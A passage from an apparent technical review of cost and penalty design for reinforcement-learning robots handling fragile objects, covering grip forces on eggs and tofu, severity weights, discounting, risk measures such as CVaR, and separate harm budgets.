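| Soapy steel | 0.05 | 5.9 N | 8.9 N |

On bare steel, the range runs from about 0.6 to 37 N, but the friction measurements varied a lot. One standard deviation below the Teflon average, μ is about 0.07, and the minimum force rises to 4.2 N. The upper limit can also be much lower than 37 N if a narrow or uneven fingertip concentrates the force. If such a fingertip cracks the shell at 8 N, the robot can hold a soapy egg still but can't lift it at 5 m/s² without dropping or breaking it. Rubber pads reduce the minimum force. *Mechanical behavior and physical properties of chicken egg* (Altuntas and Sekeroglu, 2010) reports the most friction on rubber and the least on glass.

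With rigid fingers, a very small movement also covers the whole range of safe forces. The study of ageing hens measured a shell stiffness of about 75 N per millimetre, so the gripper goes from barely holding the egg to cracking it within about half a millimetre of closing. Many grippers accept only position commands, and an error of 0.1 mm changes the force by 7.5 N. If soft pads compress by a total of 1 mm for every 2 N, the same range of forces covers more than 18 mm.

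The controller in Wang and colleagues' experiment uses trial and error to search for the range of forces that hold an object without crushing it. It closes lightly, lifts the object a little and checks for slipping. If the object slips, the controller lowers it, grips it again with 1.2 times the current and repeats the test. If force is proportional to current, a grip that holds after a slip is at most 1.2 times as strong as necessary. The method therefore exceeds the range only if the range is very narrow or the first grip is too strong. On a glass beaker coated with soap, one run took 13 test lifts. The controller lifted the beaker in all 7 trials when it weighed 51 g, but in only 7 of 11 when it weighed 167 g.

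### Why force penalties teach robots not to touch

The simplest way to encourage a gentle grip is to penalize all contact force, but the best policy may then be to leave the object alone. Suppose lifting an egg gives a reward of 10, and the penalty is 0.2 per newton per step. Holding the egg on bare steel with the lowest possible force, 0.58 N, for 100 steps incurs a penalty of 11.6. This exceeds the reward, so the robot won't learn to pick up the egg however long it trains. Penalizing only force above a limit, as for collisions, removes this problem.

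Training can also fail when touching would be worthwhile, because a beginner touches things clumsily. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with a five-fingered robot hand that had to press a block with more than 5 N. They penalized impact, which they defined as the increase in force from one step to the next:

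m = max(0, fₜ₊₁ − fₜ)

penalty = m · (1 − 1 / (1 + e^{2(m − 2)}))

The second formula barely penalizes small increases and applies nearly the full penalty to large ones. Pressing the block earned a reward of 1. For a single finger, ignoring discounting, the formula gives these results.

| How the finger reaches 5 N | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 5 N | 4.99 | −3.99 |
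| Two steps of 2.5 N | 3.66 | −2.66 |
| Five steps of 1 N | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Ten steps of 0.5 N | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Never touches the block | 0 | 0 |

A slow press is better than no press, but a robot that starts with random movements mostly experiences the outcomes in the first two rows. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with this penalty learned to avoid contact altogether and never learned the task.

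The remedy was to reward curiosity about the penalty. Five neural networks predicted the penalty for each action, and the robot earned a bonus when the predictions were wrong, mainly where the penalty was small. This encouraged light touches. With the bonus, the robot learned as quickly to press the block as it did without any penalty, and its impacts were smaller. A bonus for surprising movements in general did not work, because the robot explored unusual hand positions and made little contact.

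In a second task, the block counted as broken if the impact exceeded 3 N, which ended the episode with a reward of −0.5. Success gave a reward of 5. Policies trained without the impact penalty failed completely because they broke the block a few times and then avoided it. So a penalty for breakage alone can also cause avoidance. The impact penalty helped here because it distinguished nearly gentle touches from violent ones before the robot had ever succeeded. The curiosity bonus also worked better than the other methods when a real robot hand pressed a foam block, although Huang and colleagues ran each method only three times in that experiment.

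Huang and colleagues' penalty is better suited to knocks than to squeezes. A grip that tightens by 0.5 N per step up to 40 N would crack many eggs, but its total penalty is only 1.9, less than half that of a single 5 N tap, and holding the grip at 40 N adds nothing. They suggested penalizing total force as a possible extension.

### Penalizing stress inside soft objects

Ikemura, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, penalized the stress inside an object instead of the force on its surface. Stress is force per unit area, in pascals (Pa). They trained a robot arm with an ordinary two-fingered gripper to pick up and push tofu. The policy receives the visible surface of the tofu from a depth camera, the position of the gripper and the distance between its fingers. The robot has no touch sensors,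 and the stress is calculated only in simulation.

The simulator represents the tofu as a large number of particles. It computes the stress on each one in every direction, then reduces it to a single number, the von Mises stress:

σ = √( ½ [ (σ₁ − σ₂)² + (σ₂ − σ₃)² + (σ₃ − σ₁)² ] )

Here σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ are the stresses along three perpendicular directions, chosen so that no sideways force acts between them. Equal pressure from all sides gives 0, because it does not change the object's shape. A pressure of 3,000 Pa along only one direction gives 3,000 Pa.

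The penalty then needs one number for the whole piece of tofu. The average over all particles can be the same for a firm grasp across a whole side and a sharp pinch at one corner, although the pinch is more likely to cause damage. The highest value detects the pinch but fluctuates too much from step to step. Ikemura and colleagues therefore combined the average, σ_mean, with the median of the highest 10% of values, σ_top:

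penalty per step = 0.00005 · (0.8 σ_top + 0.2 σ_mean)² / 6,000

If σ_top is 10,000 Pa and σ_mean is 2,500 Pa, the bracketed term is 8,500 and the penalty is 0.60. Halving both stresses reduces the penalty to 0.15. The formula penalizes any stress, however small, and does not use the stress at which tofu breaks, so it measures how gently the robot handles the tofu more than whether the tofu is damaged.

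With these numbers, the penalty could discourage contact. At each step, the robot can receive up to 0.3 for being close to the tofu, 0.7 for lifting it, 1 for bringing it near the goal and 2 for reaching the goal. It can collect most of the 0.3 by placing its open fingers around the tofu. Closing them would add a penalty of 0.60 per step in the example above, before the robot receives any reward for lifting.

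Ikemura and colleagues used two methods to get past this stage. The first was a curriculum, which orders tasks from easier to harder. The robot practised on a rigid object of the same shape until the policy stopped improving, then switched to the soft tofu with its stress penalty. This also saved computing time, because simulating soft objects requires much finer time steps. The second method was to add 20 demonstrations per task, recorded by a person steering the simulated robot with a keyboard. Half of every training batch came from these demonstrations and half from the robot's own attempts.

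The combinations were tested on a cylinder of simulated tofu. Peak stress is the highest stress on any particle during an episode, averaged over successful episodes and given in kilopascals (kPa). An episode counts as a success even if the robot damages the tofu.

| Training method | Pick-up success | Peak stress | Push success | Peak stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 90% | 32.9 | 83% | 7.8 |
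| Penalty | 0% | – | 72% | 8.3 |
| Curriculum | 97% | 25.4 | 95% | 5.9 |
| Demonstrations | 95% | 23.9 | 83% | 5.6 |
| Curriculum and demonstrations | 98% | 24.7 | 84% | 6.0 |
| Penalty and curriculum | 90% | 22.6 | 93% | 6.0 |
| Penalty and demonstrations | 97% | 17.8 | 83% | 4.9 |
| All three | 98% | 16.9 | 88% | 6.6 |
| Copying demonstrations, without reinforcement learning | 44% | 13.4 | 36% | 4.6 |

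With the penalty alone, the robot never picked up the tofu but still pushed it to the goal in 72% of episodes. Pushing causes much less stress, and because the penalty grows with the square of the stress, the penalty for pushing is probably too small to prevent contact.

The penalty clearly helped with picking up objects. Adding it to the curriculum and demonstrations lowered peak stress by 32%, and adding it to demonstrations alone lowered it by 26%. For pushing, the penalty helped only when added to demonstrations alone. It made no difference with the curriculum alone, and with both aids peak stress was slightly higher than without the penalty. Ikemura and colleagues report 36.5% less stress than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but this figure includes the effect of the curriculum and demonstrations, so it overstates the penalty's own effect.

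Each policy made ten attempts on a real robot, without further training, to grip a foam cube soaked with 21 g of water. More water squeezed out meant the gripper had pressed harder.

| Training method | Pick-up success | Water lost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 100% | 41.9% |
| Penalty and demonstrations | 100% | 10.0% |
| All three | 90% | 21.7% |
| Copying demonstrations | 40% | 9.5% |

This is a clever way to measure force, because a kitchen scale can detect the effect. The policy with all three components squeezed out twice as much water as the one without the curriculum, so the curriculum did not help here. Simulated tests with cubes of tofu had given the same order, with peak stresses of 15.1 kPa with the curriculum and 12.8 kPa without it.

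The evidence from real tofu is weaker because Ikemura and colleagues did not repeat the trials, to avoid wasting food, and so report no damage rate. In the examples they show, the two policies with penalty and demonstrations leave the tofu intact, while the others damage it or fail.

### A simulated egg that shatters

Tofu deforms gradually, but an egg breaks with little warning. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Grounded Policy*, built a simulated egg that shatters when the contact force exceeds a preset threshold, but they do not publish the threshold. A five-fingered hand has to lift the egg and hold it for 4 seconds without dropping or cracking it. The hand has 748 sensing points that each measure force in three directions.

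The two-stage policy learns from 100 demonstrations instead of rewards and costs, so the threshold affects which attempts succeed but never produces a penalty.

1. It predicts the positions of the hand's joints and the touch readings over the next 16 steps.
2. A second network converts each prediction into target positions for the joints. When the egg stops a finger short of its target, the controller pushes in proportion to the remaining gap, so the targets determine the grip force.

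They compared it with two policies that predict target positions directly, running each policy 250 times.

| Policy | Lifted and held the egg |
|---|---|
| Cameras only | 53.2% |
| Cameras and touch | 70.0% |
| Contact-Grounded Policy | 74.8% |

Touch sensing accounts for most of the improvement. The further gain of 4.8 percentage points is 12 episodes out of 250, which could be chance. The success rates also don't distinguish dropped eggs from crushed ones, although drops call for a firmer grip and breaks for a looser one. A cost function for this task should therefore record the two separately. Xu and colleagues tested the egg only in simulation.

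### Inferring contact from the gripper's motor

Most robots do not have hundreds of touch sensors, but many grippers report their motor's current, position and speed. When the fingers meet an object, they slow down and the current rises. In *MIM-VLA*, Lee, Koo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognize contact from these signals. They recorded 360 grasps of 18 objects, and people labelled when the fingers were touching the object and whether the gripper was idle, closing, squeezing, holding or opening. The network summarizes the recent signals in 128 numbers, which the vision-language-action model SmolVLA uses to control the gripper.

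For fragile objects, Lee and colleagues keep the arm still and use a version of the policy that doesn't take camera images. The gripper closes slowly until the network detects contact and the fingers lag behind their commanded position. The policy then holds the object for 10 seconds and releases it. A fixed rule limits further closing after contact to 0.012 radians. They count a grasp as damage-free if the object does not fall and shows no crack, rupture or permanent mark afterwards.

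The experiments compared MIM-VLA with a similar policy that has no record of the motor signals, and with one that receives the recent motor current. The cherry tomato and the biscuit were among the training objects, while the raw egg was new.

| Object | No motor history | Recent current | MIM-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry tomato | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Oreo biscuit | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
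| Both familiar objects | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Raw egg | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

The improvement on familiar objects is substantial. The difference between 3 and 6 successes with the egg could be due to chance, and a robot that fails with 14 eggs out of 20 isn't reliable enough to use in a kitchen. The limit on further closing may be part of the problem. For a finger that pivots 5 cm from its tip, the limit of 0.012 radians lets the tip move 0.6 mm, slightly more than the distance between holding an egg and cracking it with rigid fingers.

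The policy also squeezed soft objects less. At the tightest point of the grip, familiar soft objects lost 14% of their visible area in the camera image, compared with 31% for the version without motor history and 24% for the version with recent current.

### What to charge a robot without touch sensing for

A simulator can penalize forces that the robot cannot measure, but the policy can learn from the penalty only if something it observes changes with the force. Pressing on a 4 cm cube of tofu with 1 N compresses it by about 3 mm, if its stiffness is in the middle of the range that Ikemura and colleagues simulated. The robot can detect this from either the camera image or the gripper's position. The same force compresses an egg by about 0.013 mm, which is probably too small to detect from either.

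A policy with only a camera can learn a grip force that works on average for eggs, but it can't adjust to each egg. Sometimes no single force works for objects that look the same. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, an empty 50 g carton needs 0.5 N per finger and a full 300 g carton needs 2.9 N. If the two look the same and the empty one buckles at 2 N, any fixed force will crush the empty one or drop the full one. A higher penalty for crushing would only make the policy drop more full cartons.

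Outside the simulator, the cost itself has to come from signals that exist on the real robot. Without touch sensors, a designer can still charge for several things:

- a drop, which a camera can see;
- visible damage after the robot releases the object;
- closing the gripper further after contact, which the motor's position shows;
- unusually high motor current, as a rough sign of a hard squeeze.

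Motor current depends on how the gripper is moving as well as on grip force, so it can't replace a force measurement without calibration. A cost of "1 per newton above 10 N" therefore needs a force sensor or a calibrated motor. *Control Architecture for Safe Grasping of Fragile Objects* (Pavlic, Geier and colleagues, 2026) added force and torque sensing to a gripper that accepts only position commands. During the grasp, the controller estimates how much force the object needs, which prevented slipping without excessive squeezing.

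Cracks are particularly hard to detect from motor signals alone. Wang and colleagues scored detectors on a scale where 1 means no missed events and no false alarms. Detectors using only these signals scored 0.58 for cracks and 0.75 for slips. Adding two thin vibration-sensing films to one finger raised the scores to 0.85 and 0.92. The sensing hardware cost about $84.

Even a perfect crack detector detects damage only after it has happened. A robot can usually tighten its grip in time to save a slipping object, but once an object cracks, the robot can only stop squeezing. The late signal is still useful for training, but each example of a crack on a real robot breaks an egg, so most of this training has to take place in simulation or with substitutes such as wet foam.

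## Adding different harms into one number

A robot in a kitchen can scuff a wall, knock over a bottle and crack an egg in a single episode. A cumulative cost adds up these harms across types and time steps, and training and testing then average the total over many episodes. At each stage, a large amount of one harm can hide a change in another.

### Walls and cups

Suppose policy A touches walls ten times per episode and breaks nothing, while policy B touches a wall once and breaks a cup. If every event costs 1, A costs 10 and B costs 2, so minimizing cost selects B. If breaking the cup has a severity weight of w instead, B costs 1 + w, and A has the lower cost once w exceeds 9.

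One way to choose w is to put a price on both harms. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) assumes that all of a robot's costs are in money, which gives the total a tangible meaning. If a scuff costs €2 to paint over and a cup costs €6 to replace, A costs €20 and B costs €8, so B is still better. If the robot has soft bumpers that leave no marks, the touches cost nothing and A is better. But many harms have no obvious price. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier remark that it is hard to put a meaningful dollar figure on a scuffed wall or a dropped fork.

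In Safety-CHORES, Zhang and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to every violation of every rule, which avoids having to decide how much worse one harm is than another. They argue that binary costs are clear and easy to interpret, and that severity depends on context, since broken glassware in a laboratory can be worse than a dropped cup at home. They call severity weights crucial for real-world use, but leave them to future work.

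The argument about context is a good reason not to build one set of weights into a benchmark, but assigning a cost of 1 to everything is also a set of weights. It is a strange one, because a robot that pushes into a corner for 50 steps gets the same total cost as one that has 50 separate accidents with fragile objects. Health points have a similar problem. Every object in OopsieVerse starts with 100, so destroying a wineglass counts as much as destroying a laptop unless the designer adds a weight.

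If a study reports each kind of harm separately, readers can apply their own weights. Zhang and colleagues reported the average cost per episode of each kind of harm for three policies: SPOC, which they started from; FLaRe, which is SPOC after further reinforcement learning for task success alone; and their own safety-trained policy.

| Rule | SPOC | FLaRe | Safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 |
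| Blind spot | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 |
| Fragile collection | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Total | 13.279 | 12.010 | 1.770 |

Corners and blind spots make up 94% of SPOC's cost, so the total barely reflects the other three rules. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as a consistent improvement across all five rules, which holds against SPOC. Compared with FLaRe, the safety-trained policy's total is 85% lower, but its cost for dangerous equipment is more than three times as high. If each average covers 200 episodes, as in the Safety-ObjNav test, the equipment costs correspond to only 13 violations for the safety-trained policy and 4 for FLaRe, so a few bad episodes could explain the difference.

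With a weight of w on the dangerous-equipment rule and 1 on the others, FLaRe's total cost is 11.99 + 0.020w and the safety-trained policy's is 1.705 + 0.065w. FLaRe therefore has the lower cost only when w is above about 229. That weight seems far too high for a handsaw lying on a bench, but it may be reasonable for a grenade, which is also on the list of dangerous equipment.

The result is less sensitive to the weights for the three object rules together. In the next table, every violation of those rules has the same weight, and the two collision rules keep a weight of 1.

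| Weight on object rules | FLaRe | Safety-trained | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 1.8 | 85% |
| 10 | 16.4 | 3.1 | 81% |
| 100 | 60.5 | 16.1 | 73% |

Even if only the object rules count, the reduction is 70%, so the choice of weights hardly affects the conclusion that safety training helped. These calculations apply new weights to a policy trained with equal ones, so using different weights during training might still change what a policy learns.

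### How one task dominates the headline result

Zhang and colleagues' main reported result is an average cost reduction of 83.58% compared with FLaRe, calculated by adding up the costs of the three tasks.

| Task | FLaRe | Safety-trained | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-ObjNav | 12.356 | 1.854 | 85.0% |
| Safety-PickUp | 7.076 | 0.372 | 94.7% |
| Safety-Fetch | 43.364 | 8.084 | 81.4% |
| Sum | 62.796 | 10.310 | 83.58% |

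Safety-Fetch accounts for 69% of FLaRe's sum, so it has more than twice as much influence on the result as the other two tasks combined. If safety training had achieved nothing on Safety-PickUp, the headline figure would still be 73%. The average of the three separate percentages is 87.0%, so the summing did not flatter the method. (Another table in the paper puts the Safety-Fetch cost at 8.984, which would make the headline 82.1%.)

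A sum over tasks is appropriate for a robot that performs all three equally often, but the Safety-PickUp result is more informative for one that mostly picks things up from a counter.

### Late harm

SafeVLA uses a discount factor, γ, of 0.99, so a breakage at step 500 counts for only about 0.7% as much as one at the start, even though the damage is the same. Discounting keeps infinite sums finite and tends to make learning more stable, but these benefits are unrelated to how bad the damage is.

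The effect on a budget is easiest to see from the amount that remains. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the remaining budget η as the largest cost the robot could incur at the current step without exceeding its limit. It starts at d and changes as follows:

ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − cₜ) / γ

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the robot uses up its budget. With γ at 0.99, unused budget grows by about 1% per step. A robot that starts with a budget of one broken cup and breaks nothing for 500 steps could then break 152 cups at once and stay within budget.

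A limit on the average is just as lenient. Under a discounted budget of 0.05, a policy may break a cup in every episode as long as it does so after step 298, even though the budget appears to allow only one broken cup in twenty episodes. This is a particular problem for tasks like Safety-Fetch, in which the robot searches first and handles objects last, because discounting reduces the cost of crushing or dropping things more than the cost of driving into walls on the way.

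The simplest remedy is to drop the discount for costs, as Ray and colleagues did for episodes of fixed length. A discount factor closer to 1 also helps. With a factor of 0.999, a breakage at step 500 counts for 61% of its undiscounted cost, and with 0.9999 it counts for 95%.

Another remedy is to restart the discounting at every step. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, a different group from the one behind SafeVLA) requires the expected discounted cost from each visited state onwards to stay below a limit δ. A breakage at step 500 then counts almost fully at step 499, when the robot may still be able to prevent it. The paper sets δ to 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, this rules out any state from which the robot is certain to break a cup within the next 229 steps.

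However, the same limit allows a steady 0.1% chance of breakage per step, because 0.001 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.1. Over 600 steps, that gives a 45% chance of at least one breakage. So limiting near-term risk at every step can still allow a high risk over a whole episode.

The same paper explains why the obvious alternatives are difficult. When the budget for a whole episode is close to zero, policies often either stop improving or exceed it, because training has trouble finding the bad action in an episode that may contain thousands of steps. Limiting the cost of each step separately fails because some actions have consequences much later, and a robot in a bad state may be unable to get out of it in a single step, like the gripper that was already too close to the vase to brake.

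### Frequent scratches and rare disasters

Averaging over episodes hides how the harm is distributed. Suppose one policy leaves a scratch with a cost of 1 in every episode. Another starts a fire with a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 1,000 and does no harm in the rest. Both have an average cost of 1. The table compares them under different measures, assuming that the harm always happens at the same step.

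| Measure | Scratches | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 1 | 1 |
| Highest average cost at any step | 1 | 1 |
| Highest possible cost at any step | 1 | 1,000 |
| Probability of any harm | 100% | 0.1% |
| Probability of a cost above 10 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Average of the worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 20 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% of episodes | 1 | 1,000 |

Neither a limit on the average cost nor a limit on the average cost at each step can distinguish the two policies. A limit on the probability of any harm favours the policy that risks a fire. A limit on the probability of a cost above 10 allows the scratches, but it treats a fire that costs 1,000 the same as one that costs a million.

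According to Majumdar and Pavone, probability limits are suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not where costs vary widely. They illustrate this with two controllers whose costs have the following probabilities.

| Probability | Controller 1 | Controller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 2 | 1.99 |
| 20% | 3 | 10,000,000,000 |

Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest cost that a controller has at most a chosen probability of exceeding. At a probability of 30%, VaR is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR would choose the second.

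Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst few per cent of cases. In the fire example, the worst 5% of 1,000 episodes are 50 episodes, one of which costs 1,000, so the CVaR is 20. Majumdar and Pavone recommend a family of measures that includes CVaR, the plain average and the worst case. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has already replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

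Judging a controller by its worst case is usually too strict. As Majumdar and Pavone put it, a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. They also reject a popular compromise, which is to add the variance of the cost to its average. Suppose one controller has equally likely costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has 2, 2, 3 and 4. The second is never better, but its average plus variance is lower (3.44 compared with 3.75) because its costs are less spread out.

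A designer could also keep the average and give fires a much higher weight. Majumdar and Pavone warn that this can turn into "cost function hacking", which may make the robot behave irrationally. The warning is fair, but a higher weight seems reasonable for a few well-understood disasters, and it is much simpler to train with.

CVaR can be inconsistent when a robot makes a sequence of decisions. A plan can exceed a CVaR limit when evaluated at the start, yet meet the same limit from every state the robot could be in one step later. Applying CVaR step by step removes this inconsistency, but the resulting number is harder to interpret.

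Sometimes a limit on the average is enough to control a probability. Wachi and colleagues set out the relevant inequality:

probability of at least one unsafe step ≤ expected number of unsafe steps

An undiscounted budget of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode therefore guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain an unsafe step. The budget can be much stricter than this guarantee requires. A robot that gets stuck against a wall for 50 steps in 1% of episodes averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, ten times the budget, although 99% of its episodes are safe. The guarantee doesn't hold with discounting, since the policy that breaks a cup late in every episode can still meet the budget.

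Tail measures also depend on the severity weights. Zhang and colleagues report that their safety-trained policy had no episodes with a cumulative cost above 10, and that its highest cost was a thirty-fifth of FLaRe's. This is encouraging for a method that limits only the average. But every violation adds 1 to the cost per step, so a high total means many violations, most likely repeated collisions. An episode in which the robot knocks a knife onto the floor once would add only 1 and would not appear in the tail. Zhang and colleagues name both CVaR and severity weights as future work, and a designer would need both to address rare disasters.

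### A limit on expected damage

*Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held, McCarthy and colleagues, 2017) lets a robot arm use more strength as its behaviour becomes safer. The method limits the expected damage, E[d] ≤ D_safe, and converts this into a limit on motor torque.

1. They assume that damage can occur only when the robot breaks a safety constraint, such as a minimum distance, which happens with probability p.
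2. The expected damage is then at most p · d_max, where d_max is the most damage that one violation can do.
3. They assume that d_max is proportional to the torque limit T. In suitable units, the condition becomes p · T ≤ D_safe.
4. After each round of training, they measure p, estimate how far it could rise in the next round, and set T to D_safe divided by this higher value, p′.

If D_safe is 2 and p′ is 0.5, the torque limit is 4. When p′ falls to 0.1, the limit rises to 20. The estimate of p′ is deliberately pessimistic, counting as a possible new violation every case in which the policy commanded more torque than the old limit allowed.

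This is one of the few methods that represent the probability and severity of harm separately, and it lets the designer reduce severity directly. But because it limits the product of probability and severity, it treats a 50% chance of a weak blow as equal to a 1% chance of a blow fifty times as strong, just as an average treats the scratches and the fire as equal.

The assumption that damage is proportional to torque is also doubtful for fragile objects. If a wineglass breaks above a certain force, halving the torque either prevents the breakage or makes no difference. Held and colleagues leave the real relationship between torque and damage open and note that their method works with other formulas, so a designer could replace the proportional formula with a damage model.

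### A separate budget for each harm

The designer can avoid comparing walls with cups by giving each its own budget. If the budgets are 12 wall touches and 0.01 broken cups per episode, policy A is acceptable and policy B is not, whatever a cup is worth. Each budget has its own unit, and a reduction in one harm can't make up for an increase in another.

SafeVLA (Zhang et al.) defines a separate limit for each cost in its problem statement, but its training procedure adds the costs together and compares the sum with a single budget. This budget is 20% of FLaRe's cost, or about 2.3 per episode for Safety-ObjNav. A policy that caused 2.3 accidents with fragile objects per episode and did no other harm would have met it, although SPOC caused only 0.2 such accidents per episode.

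Applying the same 20% to each rule separately gives a different picture of the trained policy.

| Rule | 20% of FLaRe's cost | Safety-trained | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 1.558 | 0.535 | Yes |
| Blind spot | 0.746 | 1.090 | No |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.004 | 0.065 | No |
| Fragile collection | 0.050 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Critical point | 0.044 | 0.055 | No |
| Total | 2.402 | 1.770 | Yes |

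The policy meets the total budget but would exceed three of the five separate budgets. This isn't a training failure, because training constrained only the total, but it shows how loosely a single budget limits each kind of harm.

The main objection is that someone still has to set the budgets, and there are now five instead of one. Zhang and colleagues chose a percentage to avoid arbitrary absolute values, but allowing a fifth of FLaRe's contact with dangerous equipment is also arbitrary. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prefer constraints to hand-picked weights, but their method still needs someone to supply a threshold for every requirement.

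Budgets are easier to interpret than weights, but checking that a policy meets a very small budget takes many test episodes. The limit of 0.004 for dangerous equipment corresponds to one violation in 250 episodes, and the Safety-ObjNav test has only 200.

It may also be impossible to meet several budgets at once, and separate limits can add up to a large overall risk. If the limits allow each of five harms in 5% of episodes, up to 25% of episodes could contain at least one of them.

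A sensible compromise is to weight the harms that money can fix, such as scuffs and broken cups, and add them together under one budget. Harms that nobody would accept in exchange for fewer scuffs, such as injuries and fires, should each have a separate budget.

### What a single reward cannot express

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that an ordinary reward usually cannot replace separate budgets. Such a reward gives one number for each state and action and ignores what happened earlier. In their definition, a reward expresses a task if it ranks all policies in the desired order. They care about the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

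Their theorem is that one reward can replace several only if the desired ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. A cost is a reward with a minus sign, so the theorem applies to costs too. Apart from trivial cases, no single reward can express any of these rankings:

- keep the cost within a budget, then maximise the task reward;
- minimise injuries first, and use broken objects only to decide between policies with equal injuries;
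- judge each policy by whichever of its harms is worst.

The theorem is weaker than it may seem, because a designer often only needs a reward that makes the desired policy the best one. Such a reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. But the best policy under a budget may have to choose actions at random.

In the earlier example of the cup and the wine glass, the direct route earned an average reward of 9.5 and toppled one glass per episode, while the detour earned 7 and toppled 0.1. With a budget of 0.5 toppled glasses per episode, the best policy takes the direct route in 44% of episodes, for an average reward of 8.1. If the designer instead subtracts a penalty for each toppled glass, the best choice switches from the direct route to the detour at a penalty of about 2.8. At exactly that value, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so no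 penalty singles out the mixture that is best under the budget.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a similar example in which a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. No fixed weights for the three places make it do this reliably, so they keep adjusting the weights while the robot operates, which makes a neglected region more valuable. For breakage, though, one could also read the glass example as a criticism of average budgets. A robot that knocks over a glass in half of its episodes because its budget allows it is not obviously better than one that always takes the detour.

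Skalse and Abate's second theorem is about risk. A designer might want the penalty to grow with the square of the number of cups broken in an episode, so that one very bad episode counts more than several slightly bad ones. The first broken cup should then add 1 to the penalty, the second 3 and the third 5. A cost that depends only on the current state and action cannot do this if the state does not record how many cups are already broken. The theorem, which assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, rules out every such transformation of the total except rescaling it and adding a constant.

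The theorem still allows severity weights, because it concerns the sum over an episode and these weights depend only on the current step. For example, a cost can assign 1,000 to a fire and 1 to a scratch, or it can equal the square of a contact force.

Adding the missing information to the state solves the problem. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost so far, which allows training with limits on the average, on a probability or on CVaR. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a related method from 2022 that tracks the remaining budget and sets the reward to minus infinity once the robot exceeds the budget. That method aims to keep every episode within the limit, rather than the average. Health values add similar information to the state about damage to each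 object.

Some costs depend on what the robot could still do. Skalse and Abate give the example of instructing a robot to always be able to return to its starting state, and they put work on side effects, such as relative reachability, in the same category. An ordinary reward can express such an instruction in any one environment, but someone has to work out which states allow a return. With rare exceptions, no single reward expresses it in every environment. A cost for lost options that works in one kitchen may therefore be wrong in another unless the program recalculates it.

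Abel and colleagues also proved that some tasks, defined as a set of acceptable policies, can't be expressed by any ordinary reward. For example, if a robot on a grid may go in any direction but must never change direction, no ordinary reward makes exactly those policies the best, because the robot's position doesn't show which way it went before. They also found an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward exists for a given small environment. In most of their tests with randomly chosen sets of policies, some of the sets had no suitable reward.

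This result matters less for physical damage, because a program can detect a breakage or a collision in a single transition. One of the counterexamples involves two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches, but a robot that would smash a vase in a room it never enters does no damage. The result matters more for rules that depend on the past, such as the blind-spot rule in Safety-CHORES, because a program cannot compute that cost from the current positions of the robot and the obstacle alone.

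## Training a policy against the cost

There are four main ways to use a cost in training:

- fixed penalty: subtract the cost, multiplied by a constant, from the reward;
- Lagrange multiplier: adjust that constant during training until the cost fits a budget;
- termination: end the episode when the robot breaks a safety rule;
- gating: train for the task while the robot is safe, and only for safety when it is close to danger.

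### A fixed penalty for damage

Balaji and colleagues trained simulated robots with a fixed penalty on the output of their damage model:

r = r_task − w · (d_mech + d_therm + d_fluid)

The three d terms are the damage from force, temperature and liquid in the current step, and w is the weight of the penalty. The penalty was tested on three tasks. An episode counts as a safe success if the robot completes the task and every object's health stays above 95 out of 100.

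| Task | What the training changed | Safe success without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cereal box on a shelf with fragile objects | The random noise from which an existing policy generates its movements | 13% | 33% |
| Move a cup of water | An existing policy | 20% | 100% |
| Put a plate on a counter | A new policy, from scratch | Almost 0% | Over 80% |

The plate task is the cleanest test, because both policies started from scratch and only the reward differed. The task reward rises as the plate gets closer to its target, so without the penalty the robot learned to drop the plate. The other two tasks compare a policy before and after further training, so extra practice could also explain an improvement. That is unlikely for the water policy, which already completed its task in every episode. The cereal result is weaker, because 13% and 33% would be only 4 and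 10 episodes if the test used 30, as in the group's imitation experiments.

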